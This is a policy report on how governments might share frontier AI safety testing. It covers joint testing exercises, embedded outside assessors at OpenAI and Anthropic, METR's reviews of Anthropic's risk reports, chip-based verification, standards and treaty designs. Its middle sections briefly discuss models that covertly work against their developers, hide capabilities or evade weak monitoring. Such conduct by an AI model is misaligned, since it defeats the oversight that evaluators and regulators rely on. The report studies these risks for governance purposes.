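The network's second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

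The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and use software tools to carry out a task. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Participants tested two models in nine languages, including English, Hindi, Kiswahili and Mandarin Chinese. In its best language, one model passed about 57% of the safety tests and the other about 35%.

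Two other models graded the answers, and people checked the grades. The AI grades differed from the human ones about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages. If people would pass 50 answers out of 100 and an AI grader passes those and 23 more, the tested model's safety score rises from 50% to 73%, and a foreign regulator who sees only the score can't tell that it is inflated.

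British, Australian and EU teams also ran hacking tests on two open models, starting with identical settings and then varying them. More randomness in the output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. In 13% to 40% of failed tasks, the models had run into faults in the test computers. UK AISI noted that the models could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were.

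The organisers explain in the full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), that they wanted to study methods. These scores are therefore weak evidence about the models themselves, but better evidence that governments cannot yet exchange results without also exchanging code, settings and transcripts. AI Security Institute staff say the network's next guidance will cover agents.

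Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, counted only three published testing exercises by November 2026. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating answers to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of its institute running a model. A country that cannot run the models itself cannot repeat a test it doubts, so it has to trust a richer partner's results.

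### What outside assessors can see and publish

Until recently, outside testers often got only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but its point about timing is sound.

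Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details but cannot veto their conclusions.

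A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside OpenAI on narrower terms.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer; six people for four months | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
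| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | No published results on models used only in-house |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on each request for further access. It pays for computing but does not pay Transluce. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions, and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. If other assessors did the same, a regulator could at least compare how much access the assessors had for each report.

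Under a further restriction, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

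For a foreign regulator, the limits on publication may matter more than the limits on access. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but officials in Brussels or Tokyo will see only the public version, which will not include anything about models that OpenAI uses only in-house. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring developers to show full reports to cleared officials from any country that will rely on those reports.

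### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an audit can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made a chain of claims about whether its models might act against people's intentions, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that any known misalignment would cause little harm. From these it concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low.

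*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

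So an auditor can agree with a company's conclusion but reject much of the argument for it. A foreign regulator who read only "risk is low" would miss the more useful finding, that this conclusion could stop being true as soon as Anthropic built a more capable model. The audit also could not show that the models were safe, because neither Anthropic nor METR has a test that reliably reveals a well-hidden problem.

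The review's terms were weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's staff began working inside the company, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It required no redactions, though, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who rely on a company's own account can find bad reasoning more easily than missing facts.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central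 estimate just below two in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

That is a good argument for deep access, since the public would not otherwise have known how close the number was. But outsiders still cannot repeat the calculation without the private data, so they have to trust METR. Its record helps, because in May METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

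Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. Officials in other countries would find these reports easier to use than a single verdict, because they could see which claims had failed.

### Checking a rival that will not share its models

The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's assessors work inside their AI companies. They can test each other's open-weight models without permission, as the US government's testing centre, CAISI, did with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, but they cannot do this with unreleased models. If China offered to run American test questions on an unreleased model, the United States could not tell whether the answers came from that model or a weaker substitute.

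Most proposals for verification start with the computers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods. Some, such as satellite images, need no cooperation from the other side. Others need inspectors on site or special rules for chips.

Satellites can spot large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Consider a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

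chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,000

If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, so its site would look much like an ordinary data centre. A satellite cannot show whether the chips at either site are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

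Inspectors could also count chips. Few companies make the most advanced ones, so their sales records would give a rough total for each country. Inspectors could compare that total with the chips they find on site, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Smuggling and unreported domestic production would leave gaps in the sales records.

Inspectors would need records to find out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training, and that the developer keep the code and data used between snapshots. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether they reached the same next snapshot. They could do this on a sealed computer that both governments trust, so that the model stayed secret.

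Suppose a developer divides its records of a declared run into 1,000 segments and fakes ten. If inspectors choose 100 segments at random and repeat the computation, they miss all ten fakes about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If they repeat 300, they miss all ten about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). These checks can catch false records of the declared run, but not a second run on chips the inspectors do not know about.

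Whistleblowers might reveal that second run, since a secret frontier project needs skilled engineers and any of them could talk. Governments could offer informants money, asylum and a safe way to report. But a lack of reports would still be weak evidence of compliance in a country where an engineer could go to prison for speaking to foreigners.

In their 2025 review, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues assessed how these methods might work together. They described six largely independent layers: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and three methods that rely on people. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. But many of the devices did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

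Smaller-scale work would remain very hard to check. Inspectors could not prove that nobody had copied a model's weights to a hidden computer, or that researchers had not found a cheaper way to train the next model. They also could not tell from chip records whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. They would have to test the model itself on a computer both sides trust, and confirm that it was the same model the developer was using.

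Rivals may therefore have to settle for a compute threshold, while allies could use a capability threshold. Even a compute threshold would get harder to check as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the 32,000-chip run would need only about 3,600 chips two years later, which could fit in a building that satellite analysts would have no reason to notice.

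## How can company practice become shared rules without a treaty?

A developer's way of testing its models can become a rule in many countries without any government signing a treaty. Standards bodies can write the practice into a formal standard, which national laws then cite. A government whose market is too large to leave can require the practice, and developers may then follow it everywhere. A government can also accept compliance with someone else's rules instead of compliance with its own. By December 2026 all three routes had begun to affect frontier AI, but none had produced a common danger threshold.

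### From company practice to an ISO standard

One example is the trial that compares how well novices do a laboratory task with and without a model's help. Developers adopted such trials for their own safety frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum then described them in papers for the whole industry. The Forum's *Publications* list starts with short briefs on evaluation in 2024 and later includes a full technical report on capability assessments from April 2025. At this stage, only industry has documented the practice, and no government has approved it.

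The next step is to bring company practice to an official body. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, asked NIST, the US standards agency, to add separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models to a draft testing standard. It suggested that NIST draw on the Forum's reports and pass the draft to SC 42, the joint AI committee of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC.

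A second American project began in 2026. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, academics and civil society to help write INCITS 5942, a framework for managing risks specific to frontier AI. INCITS, the committee in charge, also prepares American positions for SC 42, so it could propose the finished framework there.

Each country has one vote at ISO. Once enough countries support a proposal and supply experts, a working group writes a draft and national bodies comment on it. To pass, the draft needs two-thirds of the votes from participating countries, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against. SC 42, the AI standards committee, had 39 participating countries in August 2024. If 30 of them vote and 22 are in favour, the draft meets the two-thirds requirement but fails because the eight votes against make up 27% of the total.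 It can still pass if enough other ISO members vote for it to bring that share down to a quarter. No country has a veto, whereas any G20 member can block a leaders' text.

Singapore has already proposed a standard to SC 42, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that the proposal was on the agenda of an April meeting for more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including the United States and China. Both countries therefore belong to a committee that could write common test methods, although China is outside the network of safety institutes.

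An ISO standard remains voluntary until a law or contract uses it. The EU has the most developed procedure for using standards in law. The European Commission asks two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, sometimes starting from an ISO text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard reflects the AI Act and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can use another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

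The first AI standard to get this status was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers high-risk uses such as recruitment but not frontier models. The AI Act lets developers of frontier models rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard for those models exists.

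California's link to standards is looser. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. If ISO published a method for novice trials, those developers would have to address it but would not have to use it.

### What a case about sardines means for AI

World trade law can push governments towards international standards even when they would rather write their own. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments that regulate a product to use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules. They can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security.

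The leading case is *EC–Sardines*. A 1989 European regulation allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru exported a related Pacific fish. Under an international food standard, sellers could call that fish sardines if they added a country, region or species name, and Peru argued that Europe had ignored the standard. Europe replied that the name would mislead its consumers. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, because a label such as "Pacific sardines" would have made clear to consumers what they were buying. Europe changed its regulation the following year.

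The Appellate Body also held that a text can count as an international standard even if countries did not adopt it by consensus, so a government could be held to an ISO standard that it voted against. The burden of proof, however, is on the complaining country. Suppose an ISO standard required extra safeguards once 20% of novices completed a laboratory task with a model's help, and country B kept its stricter trigger of 15%. A complainant would have to show that the 20% trigger achieved B's safety aim, which would be difficult if B had chosen a lower level of risk than the standard allowed.

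The rule applies only to products, though, which limits its reach over AI. A robot with a model inside is a product, but most people use frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. The WTO's services agreement is weaker on this point. When a country's rules are challenged, the international standards that the country itself applies must be taken into account. WTO members have never fully settled how to classify downloaded software, so it is unclear whether open-weight models count as products or services.

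In a later case about tuna labels, the Appellate Body decided that standards count only if the body that issues them is open to all WTO members. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum or the ten-member network of safety institutes would probably fail that test unless ISO or a similar body adopted it.

Article 2.4 also does not oblige anyone to regulate, so a country with no rules on frontier models could continue without them even if ISO published an excellent standard. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can often leave it unresolved by appealing. For frontier AI, the article at most gives governments that already plan to regulate a reason to start from the same text.

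### Do Europe's rules spread by themselves?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies apply EU rules outside Europe without any foreign government requiring it. She set out five conditions for this, and the EU meets some of them much better than others for frontier AI.

| Condition | The EU and frontier models |
|---|---|
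| A large market | Strong: about 450 million people and many business customers |
| The capacity to enforce rules | Uncertain: the power to fine developers dates only from August 2026 |
| A willingness to set strict rules | Fairly strong: the Code calls for outside testing, but developers choose their own risk limits |
| Targets that cannot move away | Strong for models sold in Europe, weak for models used only in-house elsewhere |
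| Products that are costly to split by market | Mixed |

The last condition probably matters most. Suppose the Code leads a developer to spend $3 million on biology trials and better security for its weights. The developer will do this work once, and people outside Europe will benefit, because a separate European model would cost far more and the trials produce the same knowledge wherever customers live. But if the Code also leads it to install a filter that blocks some legitimate biology questions, the developer can switch the filter on for European customers alone, or delay the European release. Meta went further in 2024 by excluding people and companies based in the EU from its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, mainly because of uncertainty over privacy rules.

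Most leading Western developers signed the Code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act if they sell in Europe, so EU rules bind more companies than those on the list.

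OpenAI provides the clearest sign that the Code has an effect outside Europe. Its framework for both California and the EU covers mass manipulation because the Code lists it, but the framework has no working danger levels for that risk, so the change is mostly on paper for now. METR's sample framework, which draws primarily on the Code, is another small sign that European wording is being adopted elsewhere.

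Other similarities are harder to attribute to the EU. The Code's drafters borrowed from company frameworks, so an American company that now follows the Code may be doing what it did before. Better evidence of EU influence would be a developer delaying a release worldwide because an outside test required by the Code was unfinished. There seems to be no public case of this yet.

Governments can also copy EU rules without making them as strict. South Korea, for example, uses a compute threshold too, but sets it about ten times higher than the EU does and has far smaller fines.

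### Accepting another government's rules

SB 53 contains a small example of the third route. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is meant to deal with catastrophic risk and its requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats it as complying with the state's reporting duty. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the rule stops meeting these conditions.

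This avoids duplicate reports without giving up enforcement, but it covers only incident reports, not safety frameworks. California can designate only federal rules, so a report to the EU does not satisfy the state's requirement. The federal government had not announced a suitable reporting rule by early December 2026.

California's legislators could extend the clause to the EU fairly easily, because a developer that met the Code's deadlines would normally meet California's general deadline too. California would still have to require faster alerts about imminent danger to life, and it would need a copy of each report.

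Governments would find it harder to accept foreign safety tests in the same way. The OECD runs a system that does this for chemicals. A laboratory tests a chemical once, using one of about 150 agreed test guidelines, and every participating government can use the data. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. The OECD estimates that this and related cooperation save governments and industry more than €309 million a year. The system depends on agreed methods and on regular checks of how countries supervise their laboratories, and frontier AI has little of either.

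Recognition can also collapse. The EU lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose privacy protection it considers adequate. Its top court struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely over American surveillance. A developer that relied on recognition of its AI tests would face the same risk, and might be wise to keep enough records to satisfy both governments.

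### The 2024 plan for safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed three groups that could write common standards in parallel, and judged each by its speed, legitimacy and expertise.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
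| The US and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
| All countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary and technical methods |

The declaration was separate from the company commitments made at the same summit. The EU and ten countries, all on fairly good terms with one another, signed it. The plan was for their institutes to write standards quickly and then submit them to SC 42. In that global group, the institutes would advise their national standards bodies, partly to stop companies from dominating the technical advice.

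The first track has progressed more slowly than its "high" rating suggested. The institutes' network, whose membership differs somewhat from the Seoul group, took until July 2026 to complete guidance on automated tests and has set no safety thresholds. In October 2026 Britain's institute, called the AI Security Institute since 2025, named its American counterpart as a partner and said that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. Most standards work focuses on finished systems, so a standard written to the 2024 plan might already fail to cover some of these risks.

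The US and China do not appear to have produced a joint standard since. The global track has been more active than the paper predicted, because Singapore took its testing proposal directly to SC 42.

Politics may also favour that track. G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina in September 2026 called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement Pillars*). Yet one of their statement's six themes was "AI for standards and standards for AI" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial*, 2026). The American government opposes new international oversight bodies but seems comfortable with voluntary standards, which leave each country free to decide what to make compulsory.

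### Too slow, or too early?

European experience supports the complaint that standards take too long. The Commission requested its AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, then moved it to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The quality management standard took 41 months from the request to gain legal force. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy four months after the request and had reached version 3.4 before the standard gained legal force.

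ISO has faster procedures. The OECD says that a publicly available specification, a lighter kind of ISO document, takes 12 to 24 months. ISO produced its net-zero climate guidelines in under six months with more than 1,200 participants, so speed does not always require a small group. Those guidelines collected general advice, whereas a biology test has to give the same result in different laboratories, and the trials needed to establish that take time however quickly the committee works.

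A standard could keep the parts that change slowly in its main text and put the parts that date quickly in an annex. The main text might require a trial of how much a model helps novices, outside review and a written decision, while the annex would list the current tasks and be reviewed every six or twelve months. A committee can start a revision without waiting for ISO's usual five-year review. National laws would then have to specify whether they cite the latest annex or a fixed version. Citing the latest gives a committee part of the legislators' power, but if countries cite fixed versions, their rules diverge again.

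The opposite worry is that a standard written now would give weak practice official approval. Stelling and colleagues gave the best company framework only 35%, so a standard that copied the industry average would require little. Under EU law, it could also protect a company that did the minimum, since a company that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform. Once companies have paid for systems and certificates built around a standard, they have a reason to resist a stricter one.

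In its comments to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum wants tests to consider "marginal risk", meaning how much danger a model adds compared with other available tools. If a standard let developers count the latest rival models as "available", the baseline would move with each release, and every new model could appear to add little danger even as the total grew. The definition of "available" in an early draft could therefore settle the choice of baseline in the industry's favour.

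One option is to write rules about outcomes. A law could require developers to show that their safeguards keep novices' success at harmful tasks below an agreed level, but let them choose the safeguards. Developers could then adopt better methods without waiting for a committee to revise the rules. This works only for outcomes that can be measured, which for now excludes most loss-of-control risks. For those, a standard would have to specify procedures, such as who reviews the evidence and who can stop a release.

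Standards can also go beyond what companies do today. Ziosi and colleagues recommended that future standards tie each threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm, specify when outside experts must take part, and set out in advance the possible consequences of a bad result, including stopping development. Until such standards exist, companies can weaken their own commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argued in August 2026 that each of the three leading developers had retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no external standard had prevented this. The group campaigns for federal regulation, but the changes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are public.

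It seems sensible to standardise incident reports, test records and terms for outside reviewers now, because mistakes there are easy to correct. Rules on danger thresholds and safeguards should have expiry dates until the tests improve.

### Who writes the standard

Large developers have the staff, the data and the motive to attend every standards meeting. The head of the Frontier Model Forum publicly backed the INCITS project and was due to chair a session on it at ANSI's summit in July 2026, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. Their involvement is proper, and a committee without developers would probably write tests that do not work. But a consumer group or a small country's standards body may have nobody who can spend two years on one document. ISO has members in 174 countries, but the OECD counted only 43 participating in the parent committee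 for information technology.

Speeding up standards work can make it even harder for groups with little money to take part. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked their AI committee to form a small group of already active experts to finish drafting six of the most delayed texts. Groups that could not afford to take part before were unlikely to get a place in it.

Public money can help groups follow standards work, and the EU already funds trade unions and consumer organisations to do so. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains developments to groups that lack their own specialists. Unions and consumer organisations can comment on European drafts, but they lack the votes that national bodies have, and funding their attendance doesn't give them access to unreleased models. Safety institutes have more of the necessary expertise, so governments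 might do better to pay institute staff to sit on the committees and publish their objections.

Three large developers may bypass the committees. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) then reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for tests before release, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

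The new body is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The comparison leaves out the legal backing that gives FINRA its power. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A developer could leave the AI body, or never join, and keep selling its models.

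Governments could make industry standards binding. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposed in December that governments build on emerging industry standards but keep authority over the requirements, with compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. A regulator could, for instance, review each of the new body's standards separately, publish its reasons, and apply those it approves to every developer that sells in its market, including non-members.

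## What treaties and international bodies have been proposed?

Treaties and international bodies might make an unwilling government adopt a danger threshold. Standards and market pressure cannot, although they can spread a test method across borders. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries asked UN members to explore a new AI institution but left open how it would work. Researchers had already published several designs, which differ most in how they treat countries that don't join.

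| Design | Who sets the rules | Who is checked | What happens to outsiders | Why a major power might join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | A new international AI organisation | Governments | Members bar their AI products and may stop selling them chips | Access to members' markets; its own regulator still oversees its companies |
| Audited market access | Governments, through global standards | Governments | They lose access to global markets | Market access |
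| Allied agency and chip agreement | National regulators, then an international agency | Companies and data centres | They cannot import advanced chips | Access to chips, or control over who gets them |
| Conditional treaty | Government safety institutes | Models and developers | No stated penalty | Assurance that rivals would have to pause too |
| Framework convention | Member states, in later protocols | Depends on the protocol | Depends on the protocol | Few firm duties at first |
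| UN-centred platform | UN and standards bodies | Governments, with risk reports from companies | Mainly damage to their reputation | An equal say in the rules |

### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. The organization would write minimum standards with national regulators and industry, and each member would pass laws to meet them. Auditors would then check the laws and whether the country's regulator could enforce them. Members would bar products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

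The organisation could, for example, require each country to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's and would now cover many models well behind the most advanced ones, but Trager and colleagues expected the organisation to adjust it.

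Under the certification proposal, international auditors would check governments rather than companies, mainly to protect secrets. International inspectors inside a frontier company would learn how it trains its models, and its home government would worry about rivals obtaining that information. With certification, only the national regulator sees inside the company. But a government could go easy on its most valuable developer, so auditors would need to look at results as well as laws, perhaps by choosing recent licences at random and asking for the evidence behind them.

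The design also leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues thought civilian rules would be easier to agree on and could serve as practice for military ones. But a government could move a risky project into its defence ministry to escape the rules.

To attract the leading AI powers, the organisation could reserve board seats for whichever countries had the most advanced AI at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Smaller countries would need seats too, or they would have little reason to accept its decisions.

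### One country that stays out

Suppose the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and 30 other countries have set up the organisation. Arvenia, an imaginary country with cheap electricity, has not joined. An Arvenian start-up has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a data centre with 20,000 imported chips. The start-up sells a customer-service assistant based on the model abroad, and Arvenian factories use the same model to design car parts.

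Arvenia has no licensing law, so it cannot get a certificate. When the members' trade rules take effect, the start-up loses its customers in every member country. A German software company that built a product on the Arvenian model must replace the model before it can sell in other member countries. Under the broadest version of the rule, members also bar the car parts, because uncertified AI was used to design them.

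Members also stop selling advanced chips to Arvenia. The data centre keeps running, but it cannot expand or buy the newer chips that its competitors are installing.

Suppose Arvenian companies sell $2 billion of AI products a year to member countries, and a licensing regulator would cost $40 million a year. The government readily passes the law and, because it has few specialists, asks the international organisation to monitor the start-up and the data centre. The organisation's staff report problems to Arvenian officials, who impose any fines themselves. After an audit, Arvenia gets its certificate and trade resumes. If a later audit finds that officials ignore the reports, Arvenia can lose the certificate again.

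### Would members impose the penalty?

Arvenia gives in because it needs the members more than they need Arvenia. The penalty would be much harder to use against a country whose models the members' companies rely on.

In a hypothetical group of ten equal members, banning a large outsider's AI products would cost each member $1 billion a year in higher prices and lost productivity. The outsider would lose $1 billion a year in sales for every market that closed. Meeting the group's standards would cost it $6.5 billion a year, so it would give in only if at least seven members enforced the ban. The ban would still work if one or two members quietly skipped it, so each is tempted to do so. But if four skipped it, the other six would be paying for a ban that no longer worked, and they would have good reason to drop it too.

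To discourage members from ignoring the ban on trade in uncertified AI, Trager and colleagues would make enforcing it a condition of certification. A member that kept buying uncertified AI would lose its own certificate and its sales to the other members. If those sales were worth $3 billion a year, the member would be risking them to save $1 billion. Governments would then enforce the ban by default, and avoiding it would take political effort. Some shipping rules already work this way.

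This helps with small and medium-sized members, but much less if the United States skips the ban, because the others would have to give up many of the best models to punish it. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few key markets left, enforcement could become optional or the agreement could collapse.

They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties tied to trade or finance were more likely to achieve what governments intended. This is encouraging but not decisive, because governments may attach trade penalties mostly to treaties they already care about, which might have done well anyway.

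Members also often could not detect what they were supposed to ban. Airport officials can turn away a plane, but a model's answers arrive over the internet, and nobody can tell from a brake disc which model helped design it. A company could rename an uncertified model and run it on a server in a member country. People can download open-weight models without buying anything. A ban on buying or hosting uncertified models, backed by audits of large companies, looks more workable than a ban on everything such models helped make.

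The narrower ban would also be easier to defend under world trade law, which lets governments restrict imports to protect life or national security. In a dispute, a panel would weigh how important the aim is, how far the ban serves it, how much trade it blocks and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues expect that controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass. That seems right for a ban on models that give serious help with weapons, but doubtful for a ban on something like a brake disc, which is no more dangerous because an unlicensed model designed it.

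Some Chinese scientists have backed a similar link between audits and trade. Chinese and Western researchers proposed red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024. In their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they asked governments to help enforce these limits by registering models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Each country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether its rules met global standards. The researchers did not name an auditor or list the goods that a ban would cover. Their support does not bind Beijing or Washington, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss as a Western plan to contain China.

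### Chips as the penalty

Far fewer countries would have to cooperate if the penalty applied only to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described four institutions that could reinforce one another. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

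1. Governments regulate frontier developers at home. Developers report large training runs in advance and might later need approval for them. Regulators audit big data centres and can hold back a dangerous release.
2. An international AI agency brings the national rules into line, monitors companies and data centres, and helps its members share the benefits of AI.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards.
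4. The United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together in a joint project.

The agency could develop from the existing network of safety institutes. It would first compare their test methods, then check whether companies had kept their published promises, and only later send inspectors into data centres. Unlike the organisation Trager and colleagues proposed, it would examine companies directly, though Belfield sees the two designs as points on a spectrum.

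The chip agreement would need only a few active members, because the companies that control the hardest steps in making advanced chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so an outsider could not rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield suggests starting with a register of who owns each chip, based on reports from as few as six companies, and adding random audits.

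Future chips could help verify their location. A trusted computer would send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip moved 2,000 kilometres farther away would take at least 13 milliseconds longer to reply than the fastest possible reply from its original site. Chips could also carry a part that stops them working without regular permission, which would let the authorities disable smuggled ones.

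Belfield acknowledges that such an agreement gives outsiders a reason to smuggle chips, build their own, or find training methods that need fewer of them. Better training methods may be the most serious problem, because the plan depends on frontier models continuing to need far more computation. Belfield thought a run of roughly 10²⁹ operations, on tens of millions of chips, was possible by 2030. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Smugglers or a young domestic industry could supply that number much more easily than tens of millions.

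The arrangement could also look unfair. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy many advanced chips and might resent having to meet standards written by the sellers. Belfield expected the agency's members to be American allies, probably without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to chip controls and American fears of spying. Unlike the American export controls of 2024, the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips by meeting the standards.

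The joint project would go furthest towards common rules, since one organisation would do the riskiest training under one set of procedures. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with allies that shared the cost and received limited access. The United States would make the final decisions. Allies could press for a real role because they control much of the chip supply, but several depend on the United States for their defence.

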